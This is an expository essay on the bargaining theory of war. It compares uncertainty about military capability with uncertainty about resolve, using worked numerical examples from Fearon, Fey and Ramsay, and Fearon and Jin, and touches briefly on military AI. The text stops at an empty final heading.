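# Uncertainty about military capability and uncertainty about resolve in crises between states, and which of them AI adds to

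## How hidden capability or hidden resolve can lead to war

An international crisis is a dispute between states that could end in war but has not yet done so. While governments in a crisis threaten, move forces and make offers, they try to judge how well the rival would fight and how much it would put up with to get its way. Political scientists call these capability and resolve, and both are hard to see from outside. A state may have plenty of one and little of the other, as when a great power loses interest in a distant quarrel that a small state nearby would fight over for years.

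Uncertainty about either military capability or resolve can start a war that neither government wanted. In bargaining theory, war is a failed negotiation and the two uncertainties are separate problems, but theorists still disagree about which is more dangerous. The question matters for military uses of artificial intelligence, which could change how accurately states judge each other's capability, resolve, or both.

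### The bargaining model of war

Most of the theory goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an article by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon asked why wars keep happening when both sides know beforehand that they are costly. He argued that even if one side expects to profit from a war, the two could agree on roughly the result they expect from the fighting and share what they save by avoiding it. He concluded that a common explanation, that leaders fight when they expect to gain more than they lose, was inadequate.

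A small model makes the argument exact. States A and B dispute something they can divide, such as a stretch of territory, and the whole of it is worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and takes everything; B wins with probability 1 − *p*. War costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and costs B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, whoever wins. What a state expects from fighting is its war payoff, its chance of winning minus its cost of war:

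- A's war payoff is *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>
- B's war payoff is 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose a peaceful division gives A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers this to war if *x* is greater than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, or equivalently if *x* is less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. So every division between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both states better off than war. These divisions form the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the combined cost of war, so it exists whenever war is costly to either state.

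In an example from Fearon, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average. Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

The result needs only three assumptions: there is a true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it; leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and the disputed good can be divided. People usually doubt the last one first. Only one person can hold a throne, for example, and the dispute over who should take Spain's led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon replies that states can nearly always add money or some other issue to the deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, so when a good seems indivisible, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

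An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) compares this change of view, in form though not in importance, to the move from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's. In the older view, war was a means to an end that justified the cost, whereas Fearon argues that a better deal was always available and tries to explain why the two sides missed it.

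### Private information and the reasons to hide it

One explanation for war is that the states do not know where the bargaining range lies. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, describes models in which one side makes a single offer. In these models, the probability of conflict goes to zero if both sides know everything, but is positive if the state making the offer is unsure of the least its rival would accept.

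The historian Geoffrey Blainey had already argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's example, if both players feel certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, the bargaining range disappears once *p* + *r* − 1 is larger than the combined cost of war.

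Fearon explains such disagreement using the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If estimates differ, either somebody is reasoning badly or the two sides know different things. Fearon's rational account therefore needs private information, which is something a state knows about itself and its rival does not. Military secrets are the obvious kind, but states also deliberately acquire private information. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites military exercises such as Russia's Zapad 1999, which helped Moscow decide how aggressive its foreign policy should be. It also cites American administrations, which privately tried to gauge the political damage at home before the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

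Fearon disagrees with Blainey that agreement about strength is enough for peace. Two states may share the same estimate of *p* while A does not know B's cost of war. A then faces the risk-return trade-off. It can make a generous offer that B is sure to accept, or a smaller one that leaves A with more if B accepts but leads to war if B refuses.

Suppose again that A and B are dividing $100 and that a war between them would be an even contest costing A $20. This time, B's cost could be anything from $0 to $40, with every value equally likely as far as A can tell. A can safely demand $50, because B expects at most $50 from war even if fighting costs it nothing. If A demands $60, B is left with $40 and will fight if its cost is below $10, which is a one-in-four chance. A then has a three-in-four chance of getting $60 and a one-in-four chance of a war worth $30, for an average of $52.50. Demanding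 $70 raises the chance of war to a half and lowers the average to $50. A's best demand is $60, so A accepts a one-in-four risk of war without any mistake in its reasoning, even though a deal better for both sides than war always exists. A would choose the safe demand of $50 only if its own cost of war were at least $40. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost is small enough.

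A could ask B what its cost is, but it would learn nothing from the answer. A B with a cost of $35 would like A to think that its cost is zero, since A would then demand less, so it would give the same answer as a B whose cost really is zero. A knows this and ignores the answer. Fearon shows that if B can say anything at no cost, A makes the same demand it would have made if B had said nothing, and the risk of war does not change (he sets aside equilibria in which A picks its demand at random). B's incentive to misrepresent its cost makes private information a cause of war. Without that incentive, the two sides could share what they know and settle.

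Fearon's example of hidden resolve is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but did little to change minds in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans also had something to hide. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg avoided asking London directly what Britain would do in a war, partly because the question would have made Germany look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a sharp warning until 29 July.

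His example of hidden capability is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought they could almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the Far East. It also knew far more than any European government, except perhaps the British, about how much a decade of reform had improved its own untested army. Most historians think Tokyo would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

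A state can back its words with an act that a bluffer would not find worthwhile, which theorists call a costly signal. For example, governments mobilise troops, build weapons, sign alliances, station soldiers abroad, or commit themselves in front of their own voters so that retreat would be embarrassing. Fearon argues that acts that create a real danger of war work well as signals, because a resolved state fears that danger less than an unresolved one does. Trying to clear up a misunderstanding can therefore raise the risk of war.

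### Why resolve appears in the model as a cost

The model treats resolve as a cost because it measures everything in units of the disputed good. Suppose a state values a territory at *v* and expects a war over it to cost *c*. Its war payoff is *pv* − *c*. Dividing by *v*, so that the territory is worth 1, gives a payoff of *p* − *c*/*v*, and the cost in the model is the ratio *c*/*v*. A war that would cost a state 10 counts as 0.1 if the state values the territory at 100 and as 0.2 if it values it at 50.

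A state can thus have a low cost in the model either because war would do it little harm or because it cares a great deal about the prize, and the model does not distinguish between the two. Fearon notes when defining the terms that if two states see little to gain from beating each other, their costs are large even if neither expects much damage. Fey and Ramsay likewise convert a hidden value of the prize into a hidden relative cost in a footnote to *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011).

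Resolve and capability are harder to separate in practice than in the model. Fearon lists a population's willingness to sustain a long war among the things that affect the course of the fighting, which would make it part of *p*. But that willingness is also plainly related to how heavily the costs weigh. A modeller has to assign each hidden fact to either capability or resolve.

### Two cases that look the same to B

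That decision matters because a hidden fact about *p* has an effect that a hidden fact about B's cost does not, as two cases show. In both, A makes an offer to B, and A's cost of war is 0.1. B may be one of two types, which are the possible versions of B that A has to consider. B knows its own type, but A does not.

In the resolve case, both states know that A's chance of winning is 0.5, but A does not know whether B's cost of war is 0 or 0.2. In the capability case, both states know that B's cost of war is 0.1, but A does not know whether its own chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.6, because that depends on how strong B is.

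| Case and type of B | A's chance of winning | B's cost of war | B's war payoff | A's war payoff | Bargaining range (A's share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve case, resolved B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Resolve case, unresolved B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Capability case, strong B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Capability case, weak B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

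B's war payoff is either 0.5 or 0.3 in both cases. In the resolve case, a resolved B expects 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 from war and an unresolved B expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In the capability case, a strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and a weak B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A strong B would therefore accept the same final offers from A as a resolved B, and a weak B the same offers as an unresolved B.

A's war payoff depends on B's type only in the capability case. With hidden resolve it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 whichever B A faces. With hidden capability it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 against a strong B and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 against a weak one. As the last column of the table shows, hidden resolve moves only one end of the bargaining range, the most that B would concede, while hidden capability moves both ends together.

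Theorists call uncertainty about resolve a case of private values, because a state's hidden information affects only its own war payoff. They call uncertainty about capability a case of interdependent values, because the hidden information affects both sides' war payoffs. *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu 2022) makes the same distinction but calls the second case common values, as many other papers do.

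Interdependence changes what A learns from a refusal. Suppose B turns down an offer of 0.4, which only the B with a war payoff of 0.5 would do. In the resolve case, A learns that its opponent is determined, but its own prospects in the war do not change. In the capability case, A learns that it will win with a probability of only 0.4 and that the war is worth only 0.3 to it. A therefore has to consider what a refusal would mean before it decides what to offer, and its best offer may differ between the two cases.

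Fey and Ramsay prove that uncertainty about capability can make it impossible to guarantee peace if the costs of war are low enough. They also give historical examples of uncertainty about resolve and about capability. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go, so its uncertainty was about resolve, a problem of private values. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself resolutely, but they were uncertain how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts, which mattered as much to them as to Israel.

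Real uncertainty will often be a mixture of the two, and the model by Gibilisco and colleagues allows for that. A hidden quantity raises or lowers the receiving state's war payoff by the same amount in every version of the game. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much of this effect comes through the odds of victory and how much through the receiver's own costs, with 0 as the resolve case and 1 as the capability case. Halfway between, B's war payoffs would still be 0.5 and 0.3, and A's would be 0.35 and 0.45.

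### Commitment problems and crisis stability

Commitment problems are a separate cause of war. Two states that know everything about each other may still fight because neither can bind itself to keep a deal it would later gain by breaking. The simplest source of this problem is an advantage to whoever strikes first. Suppose each side has a cost of war of 0.1 and an even chance of winning if both attack at once, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning to 0.55, each side must get at least 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to be content with peace. A's share must then lie between 0.45 and 0.55, which is half the original range. If striking first raises the chance to 0.6, the range shrinks to the single point 0.5, and beyond that no peaceful division is safe from a surprise attack.

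Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often get this large. He thought it more likely that they worsen other causes of war by narrowing the bargaining range, which leaves less room for error about a rival's strength or resolve. On his reading, leaders in 1914 believed so strongly in the advantage of attacking first that relatively few costly signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

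Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis has a reason to attack, especially to attack first. The term comes from nuclear strategy, and a speaker at the American Physical Society's March meeting in 2017 suggested that its classic source may be the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 paper "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". Many specialists still use it only in that context. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), for example, defines it as only the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first. The wider sense also covers conventional forces and any reason to attack, including a mistaken belief that the other side is weak or will not fight.

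## The case that uncertainty about capability is harder to settle peacefully

In the capability case of the earlier table, an even split would keep the peace with either type of B. A strong B would do no worse than in a war, and A would do no worse than by fighting a weak B. But the two bargaining ranges meet only at that point. If the costs of war fell from 0.1 to 0.05 a side, the range for A's share would run from 0.35 to 0.45 against a strong B and from 0.55 to 0.65 against a weak one, so no single division would keep the peace with both. This cannot happen in the resolve case, because any share that A and a resolved B would accept also suits an unresolved B.

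Fey and Ramsay's result about hidden strength and low-cost wars is a much more general version of this. They also prove that when states hide only their costs of war, there is always some way of negotiating that keeps the peace. These two results are the main formal support for the view that uncertainty about capability is the more dangerous kind.

### Results that hold for any negotiation

Most models of a crisis assume a fixed bargaining procedure, meaning the rules for who offers what, when, and what follows a refusal. In Fearon's model, one state makes a single demand. In others, the two sides take turns making offers, or the crisis is a contest over who backs down first.

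Fey and Ramsay object that conclusions often depend on the bargaining procedure a model assumes. In 2008, for example, Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar showed that a small change to the timing of a model with alternating offers can remove the risk-return trade-off. This is a bigger problem for models of crises than for models of elections, where candidates declare, campaign and face the voters in a fixed order. In a crisis, no fixed rules determine who may make an offer, whether a state may attack straight after a refusal (or even after an acceptance), or whether a mediator takes part.

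Fey and Ramsay therefore ask what could happen under any procedure. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which outcomes different rules can produce when people have private information. They build on a 1983 paper by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

Nobody could check every possible procedure one at a time, so Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle, which Myerson set out in 1979. Suppose two governments negotiate by some complicated procedure and have reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour. A clerk could then replace the negotiations. Each government would tell the clerk its type, and the clerk would work out how two such types would have negotiated and announce the result.

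A government gains nothing by lying to the clerk. If a weak state did better by claiming to be strong, it would also have done better by negotiating the way a strong state does, so its original behaviour would not have been its best. Honest reports are therefore also an equilibrium, and they lead to the same result as the original negotiation.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a short crisis game. A decides whether to challenge the status quo. If it does, B gives in or resists, and if B resists, A backs down or fights. Each state's cost of war is either low or high. In the equilibrium they examine, A always challenges but fights only if its cost is low, and B resists only if its cost is low. The clerk's rules then fit into a table with four entries:

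| | B reports a high cost | B reports a low cost |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports a high cost** | B gives in | A backs down |
| **A reports a low cost** | B gives in | War |

If A's cost of fighting is low, it gains nothing by reporting a high one. The lie makes no difference if B gives in, and if B resists, A has to back down when it would rather fight. With two types on each side, any negotiation, however long or complicated, reduces to a table of this size. So to show that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is enough to show that no table with honest reports can.

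### Agreements that either side can refuse

In most economic models of trade, a buyer signs a contract before learning the final terms and cannot back out afterwards. No court enforces a peace settlement between states, so Fey and Ramsay assume that agreements are voluntary, meaning that under any bargaining procedure each state has some move that leads either to war or to a settlement at least as good for it as war. In Fearon's model, for example, A can demand everything and B can refuse any offer.

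A state also uses what it learns during the talks. If the terms offered show that its rival is weak, it compares them with what it would expect to get from fighting a weak rival. The definition allows for a state that gives in with little fighting, and Fey and Ramsay classify the 1940 invasions of Denmark and Luxembourg this way.

The assumption matters because it lets either side start a war alone. Some theorists who follow Blainey assume instead that both sides must choose war, each confident of winning. Fey and Ramsay analyzed that case in a 2007 article and found no war in any equilibrium, even though both states had private information about their chances of winning.

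### Hidden resolve: a peaceful procedure always exists

Suppose both states know that the odds of victory are even, but each hides its cost of war. An arbitrator proposes that each take half of what they are disputing. A state that could fight at no cost expects exactly half from war, so it has no reason to refuse. A state with a higher cost expects less from war, so it prefers to accept. Neither has any reason to lie about its cost, since the arbitrator does not ask about it. Fey and Ramsay prove (their Proposition 2) that whatever the odds, if both sides know them, a division at those odds keeps the peace.

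Under Proposition 3, if the costs of war could be as low as zero, any procedure that always keeps the peace must give each state, on average, a share of what is in dispute equal to its chance of winning. That share doesn't depend on the state's cost of war, so greater resolve doesn't increase it.

A state's cost of fighting affects its payoff only if there is a war, so resolved and unresolved states value every peaceful settlement identically. If behaving like a resolved state brought better terms, an unresolved state would behave that way too, and it could do so safely because the procedure never leads to war. A state must therefore expect the same terms whatever its cost of fighting. Those terms must satisfy a state that could fight at no cost, which means giving each side a share at least equal to its chance of winning. The two chances add up to 1, so each side's share must exactly equal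 its chance of winning.

A resolved state can therefore expect to do better than an unresolved one only if there is some risk of war (Corollary 1). In the earlier example with $100, A's best demand left B with $40. B accepted this if war would cost it $35. If war would cost it nothing, B did better, but only by refusing and fighting, which got it $50 on average.

These results can settle questions about models that nobody has solved. Leventoğlu and Tarar had guessed that, if neither side knew the other's costs of fighting, their game would still have a peaceful equilibrium with a division close to each side's chance of winning, perhaps after some delay. Fey and Ramsay confirm the division without solving the game. They also rule out the delay, because a late deal is worth less to both sides and could not give each a share worth its full chance of winning.

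The claim is only that a peaceful procedure exists when resolve is hidden. Hidden resolve can still lead to war, since most of the procedures that theorists have studied reward resolve and so carry that risk. A government that thinks itself unusually determined also has a motive to avoid an arbitrator who ignores determination, and Leventoğlu objects that the analysis leaves out who sets the procedure.

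### Hidden capability: the cost threshold

Now suppose that both states know each other's costs but each hides its own strength. The argument again starts by supposing that some procedure always keeps the peace, and then looks for a contradiction:

1. Every type of a state must expect the same terms, because a weak type could otherwise copy whatever a strong type does.
2. The strongest type must be willing to accept those terms. So every type of that state must get at least what its strongest type expects from war.
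3. The same is true of the other state. So the war payoffs of the two strongest types must add up to no more than 1.

If they add up to more than 1, no such procedure exists. Let *P*<sub>A</sub> be the chance of winning for the strongest type of A, averaged over all the types of B that it might be facing, and let *P*<sub>B</sub> be the same for the strongest type of B. Peace can be certain only if

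*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>B</sub> − 1.

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. If the combined cost of war is below it, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace (Proposition 5). Otherwise, a very simple procedure can (Proposition 6). It gives A the war payoff of A's strongest type and B the rest, whatever either of them says.

With hidden resolve, a peaceful settlement also has to satisfy the most resolved type on each side. But the most that either can expect from war is its chance of winning, and those chances add up to 1 because the two sides agree on the odds. With hidden capability, the two strongest types disagree about the odds. Each knows that it is strong and reasonably assumes that its rival is probably ordinary, so each expects to win more often than not.

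Hidden strength can rule out a guarantee of peace, because each side's private information about its strength affects what the other would get from fighting. Economists might find this surprising, because in the standard model of a buyer and a seller, the two can always trade efficiently if both know for certain that there is something to gain. Fey and Ramsay point out that both sides in their crises know there is something to gain from a settlement, since war is costly.

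### A worked example

Let *t*<sub>1</sub> be A's strength and *t*<sub>2</sub> be B's. Each can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and each state knows only its own. A wins a war with probability

0.5 + 0.2(*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>).

A's chance of winning therefore ranges from 0.3, if A is as weak as possible and B as strong as possible, to 0.7 in the opposite case. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

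The strongest type of A has *t*<sub>1</sub> = 1. It does not know B's strength, which is 0.5 on average, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. After subtracting the cost of war, it needs at least 0.55 to accept peace. The strongest type of B needs the same, so together they need 1.10, but there is only 1 to share. The combined cost of war is 0.1, which is below the cost threshold of 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

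Yet for every pair of types, some peaceful division is better for both states than war, since the bargaining range is always 0.1 wide. If the two strongest types meet, the true odds are even, and both would take half if each knew how strong the other was, but they cannot find out by asking. A state of middling strength expects only 0.45 from war and would settle for half, but it would also claim to be strong if a procedure gave 0.55 to states that did.

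Raising the cost of war shows where the threshold comes in:

| Each side's cost of war | What each strongest type demands | Both demands together | Fixed divisions that guarantee peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.10 | None |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Only an equal split |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Any that gives each side at least 0.45 |

If both sides instead know that the odds are even, and each hides its own costs of fighting, an equal split guarantees peace however small those costs are, even zero.

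The 0.2 in the formula for A's chance of winning measures how much hidden strength can affect the result, and the threshold equals that number. If it were 0.4, the threshold would also be 0.4, and war costs of 0.15 for each side would no longer be high enough to make a guarantee possible. So anything that made victory depend more on hidden strength, as military AI might, would raise the threshold.

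An outsider could make up the shortfall. If a third state added 0.1 to the good in dispute on condition that the two sides kept the peace, there would be 1.10 to share, enough to give each side its 0.55. Fey and Ramsay show that the subsidy needed is always the threshold minus the combined cost of war. They see this as support for the argument that the world is more peaceful when a dominant power is willing to pay for peace. But the lower the cost of war, the larger the subsidy has to be. If fighting cost nothing in this example, the subsidy would be 0.2, and Fey and Ramsay note that under other assumptions about strength it can come close to the value of the whole good.

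### Promises that cannot be trusted

In the models so far, war is a single gamble that ends the dispute. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, let the two sides keep bargaining while they fight. They also point out that Fey and Ramsay's results do not seem to need the assumption of voluntary agreements. The proof requires only that each state's terms match its war payoff on average, so hidden capability would make it impossible to guarantee peace even if states could bind themselves to a deal before seeing the terms. Fearon and Jin then show how much worse the outcome can be if states cannot bind themselves at all.

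Fearon and Jin's model has a government and a rebel group, which can stand for states A and B. A makes an offer in every period. If B refuses, the two fight until the next offer, and either side may win outright in that time. B is either weak or strong, and A does not know which. Fearon and Jin ask what happens as the time between offers becomes very short, so that slow diplomacy cannot explain a long war.

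If B hides only its costs of fighting, the war ends almost immediately. A has a strong reason to make a better offer very soon after B refuses one. B knows this and waits, so A might as well begin with terms close to those the most resolved type of B would accept. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would have to give up its high price for the same reason.

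This logic fails when capability is hidden, because A can come to regret a deal. In the earlier example, war costs each side 0.05, and A would win with a probability of 0.4 against a strong B and 0.6 against a weak one. If A demands 0.5, a strong B will refuse, since it would concede at most 0.45. So if B accepts, A learns that B is weak and that war would have been worth 0.55 to A. A is therefore slow to make such offers. If it does make them, it improves them only slowly and a weak B rarely accepts them, so the fighting goes on.

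In one of Fearon and Jin's numerical cases, state A is uncertain only about state B's costs of fighting, and makes B an offer every month. If war breaks out, it lasts about two months on average and three at most. With daily offers, it lasts three days at most. Fearon and Jin then add a little uncertainty about strength, so that B's chance of winning a decisive victory is 0.51 if it is strong and 0.49 if it is weak. With monthly offers, the average war now lasts more than four months, and the longest possible war lasts nine. Daily offers now help much less, and the average war still lasts about three months.

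All these cases assume that A will honour any deal that B accepts. Fearon and Jin next let A go back on a deal after B accepts it and keep fighting. A weak B then has good reason to refuse any terms that a strong B would refuse, because accepting them would reveal its weakness, and A could drop the deal and push for a harsher one. A therefore learns nothing about B from making offers, only from whether B survives in the field. In the version where A can drive a weak B down to its minimum, no settlement is possible until A has become pessimistic enough to offer what a strong B would accept. In a milder version, a B that is known to be weak can still get the best terms that A would grant rather than fight. A may then make some serious offers first, but a long stretch of pure fighting can follow.

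Fearon and Jin consider an insurgency in which the government thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the rebels are weak. Weak rebels would lose after a year of fighting on average, and the government can never defeat strong ones. If the government keeps its word and makes an offer every week, the war lasts at most about 2.7 years. If the rebels cannot trust the government, the war can last up to about five years by Fearon and Jin's formula, and by then the government is 98 per cent sure that the rebels are strong.

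When resolve is hidden, a weak B also fears giving itself away. But A gains from peace with every type of B on terms that the most resolved type would accept, so its best course is to offer those terms immediately. Untrusted promises therefore cause long wars when capability is hidden but not when resolve is hidden, although Fearon and Jin prove only the first result for war. They take the second from 1988 work by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole on bargaining over a rented good.

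The result fits some features of real conflicts. Warring parties often fight for long periods without changing their demands, then suddenly begin serious talks. Fearon and Jin cite Dan Reiter's study of six major wars between states, which found that leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats. One reason Reiter gives is that leaders feared a concession would look like weakness. But war aims can also stay fixed because one side expects the balance of power to shift against it, so we cannot conclude from the pattern that hidden strength is the cause.

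The political scientist Alexandre Debs reads the model in the same way but doubts that its lesson applies in other settings. His *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* (2024) studies games in which A and B bargain only once or twice. In these games, untrusted promises do not cause war, whether the uncertainty is about capability or resolve. If B expects A to raise its demands after seeing a sign of B's weakness, B asks for more in the first round to make up for revealing that weakness. This shifts the bargaining range, but A still faces the same choice between a safe demand and a risky one, and the chance of war stays the same.

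In Debs's games, B keeps whatever it receives in the first round, so A can make concessions in advance, whereas in Fearon and Jin's, A can abandon a deal before handing anything over. Which is closer to a real crisis probably depends on what the dispute is about. A state can give up territory or money at once, but if it promises to leave a border alone, it hands over nothing in advance.

Debs does find a difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, for another reason. When A and B will bargain a second time, A risks war over a wider range of beliefs than in a single round, but only when A is unsure of B's strength rather than its resolve. Strength determines whether B will survive the first battle to bargain again. A weak B that fears collapse will settle for less, so A has more to gain from a harsh demand, especially if A is the stronger state and hopes that a quick victory will spare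 it later concessions.

### How much risk remains

Fey and Ramsay prove that below the cost threshold, some risk of war remains under every procedure, but they do not show how large it is. In the example with costs of 0.05 and odds of 0.4 or 0.6, the risk is one in four if B is weak with a probability of three in four and A makes a single demand. A's best demand is then 0.65, which a weak B accepts and a strong B refuses.

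A mediator could cut that to one time in ten. B tells the mediator privately whether it is strong or weak, and the mediator draws lots:

- If B reports that it is strong, it gets 0.55 of the good with a probability of 0.6. Otherwise the talks fail and war follows.
- If B reports that it is weak, it gets 0.55 with a probability of 0.2 and 0.45 otherwise.

A weak B expects 0.47 whichever report it makes, so it has no reason to lie. The mediator never offers A terms worse than war, because when it announces that B gets 0.55, B is as likely to be weak as strong. War happens only if B is strong and the draw goes badly, with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. No procedure can lower this risk with these numbers, so hidden strength makes a one-in-ten chance of war unavoidable here. The extra risk when A makes a single demand comes from the way the two sides negotiate.

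The bargaining procedure also matters when the combined cost of war is above the threshold. In the model by Reed that Fey and Ramsay use as an illustration, A makes one offer to B, which knows the true odds. If A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the threshold is 0.1, but A's offer is certain to avoid war only if the combined cost is at least 0.2. At a combined cost of 0.15, some other procedure could guarantee peace, but a single offer from A would not.

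Hidden capability does not necessarily lead to war more often than hidden resolve does. In Fearon and Jin's numerical cases, the probability of war is between 0.56 and 0.58 if the rebels hide only their costs of fighting, and between 0.26 and 0.97 if they hide their strength. The probability is lowest when strong and weak rebels differ greatly, because almost all the weak ones accept the first offer and mainly the strong ones fight. Those wars last about a year on average, and at least 97 per cent end in military victory rather than a deal. Fearon and Jin chose the numbers to illustrate the model and warn against reading them as estimates, but the cases show that hidden strength can make wars rarer and longer.

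Fey and Ramsay also make two assumptions about what states believe. The first is a common prior, meaning that both sides start from the same view of how likely each type is. The theorem therefore doesn't cover governments that are simply overconfident. Such governments could fight even if the combined cost of war were well above the threshold, whether they had misjudged resolve or strength.

The second assumption is that the two states' strengths are independent, so A learns nothing about B's army from knowing its own. The proof needs this because otherwise strong and weak types of A would expect different reports from B and might value the same offer differently. A mediator could then check one side's report against the other's and design terms that appeal only to a state telling the truth. Independence is often doubtful in practice, since two armies that bought the same missiles or trained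 with the same ally will know something about each other's faults. Fey and Ramsay took up linked types in a separate 2009 paper.

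## Why showing strength is harder than showing resolve

Fey and Ramsay's theorem depends on weak states being able to pass for strong ones. But governments can do more than talk, and theorists have long studied the costly signals they use to show resolve. Strength is harder to show, because a rival that learns how strong its opponent is, or where that strength lies, can use that knowledge to fight better.

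### How states show resolve

One way to show resolve is to sink costs, which means spending money the state cannot recover whatever happens. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, suggests that military exercises far from the likely battlefield may be an example. A state that values a territory at 100 may be willing to spend 30 to convince its rival that it is serious, but a state that values it at 20 would not, even if the spending were certain to work. Because the money is gone by the time the state decides whether to fight, spending it informs the rival without committing the state to fight.

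Leaders can also commit themselves with a public promise. Suppose war is worth 0.3 to a state and backing down is worth 0.35, so it would back down. If its leader has promised voters to stand firm, and breaking the promise would reduce the value of backing down by 0.1, to 0.25, the state will fight. Theorists call this loss an audience cost, an idea Fearon developed in 1994. Some scholars conclude that democracies make more credible threats because their leaders answer to voters and face an open opposition.

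The third method is to run a risk of war. In the resolve case from the first section, B's war payoff is 0.5 if it is resolved and 0.3 if it is not. Suppose A is offering B 0.45 and would raise this to 0.55 if it believed B was resolved. B can convince A that it is resolved by moving its troops very close to A's, but the move has an even chance of starting a war by accident. A resolved B expects 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.525 from the move, more than the 0.5 it would get by fighting. An unresolved B expects 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.425, so it would rather accept 0.45. Any risk above 0.4 would deter an unresolved B.

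Audience costs also seem to reveal information only when there is some danger of war. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, imagines a mediator who is determined to rule out war and offers two leaders a menu of settlements. Leaders of every type then say whatever gets them the best terms, as in Fey and Ramsay's peaceful procedures, except that they also subtract the audience cost. When war is ruled out, audience costs therefore give leaders no reason to reveal what they know, however voters punish or reward them.

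The claim covers only settlements that rule out war completely, and Liu expects audience costs to be useful again when a settlement doesn't have to prevent war. The claim also applies equally to hidden strength and hidden resolve, so it cannot explain why one would be harder to show than the other.

### What the size of a demand can reveal

All three methods require a state to give something up or risk something. Robert Trager argues in *The Scope of Demands* that private statements can also convey resolve, as long as a state can choose how much to ask for.

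In 1859 Austria mobilised against Piedmont-Sardinia, which hoped to unite Italy and was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces. Other powers suggested that Austria pull its troops back while Piedmont demobilised, but Austria privately insisted that Piedmont demobilise first. The British ambassador concluded from this demand that there was "not the smallest hope" of a compromise, even though everyone already knew that Austria would prefer Piedmont to go first. Trager thinks the ambassador probably reasoned that Austria had given up a deal that Piedmont was much more likely to accept, and would have done so only if it was ready to fight for more.

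Trager's model has three possible settlements, and each side is unsure of the other's resolve. In his simulation, the state receiving the demand would concede everything with probability 0.2 and accept at least the middle settlement with probability 0.6. A moderately resolved state values war at 0.35, the middle settlement at about 0.54 and a full concession at about 0.77. If it asks for the middle settlement, it expects 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.35, or about 0.46. If it asks for everything, it expects 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.35, or about 0.43, so it asks for less. Only the most resolved state, which would rather fight than accept the middle settlement, asks for everything, so its rival can believe that a state making this demand is highly resolved.

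Words can convey resolve only if both sides share in the gains from avoiding war and larger demands are less likely to succeed even when the rival believes them. Fearon's model, in which words convey nothing, does not meet the first condition. In it, a state that convinces its rival of its resolve gets an offer worth exactly as much as war, so it gains nothing by being believed. Words also fail to convey resolve if the rival would probably concede everything, because a state then gains by bluffing, or if the rival is so stubborn that asking for a compromise is pointless.

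In Trager's model, both sides know the odds of victory, and the rival cannot use what it learns to improve its own odds, though in many crises it could.

### Signals that change the odds

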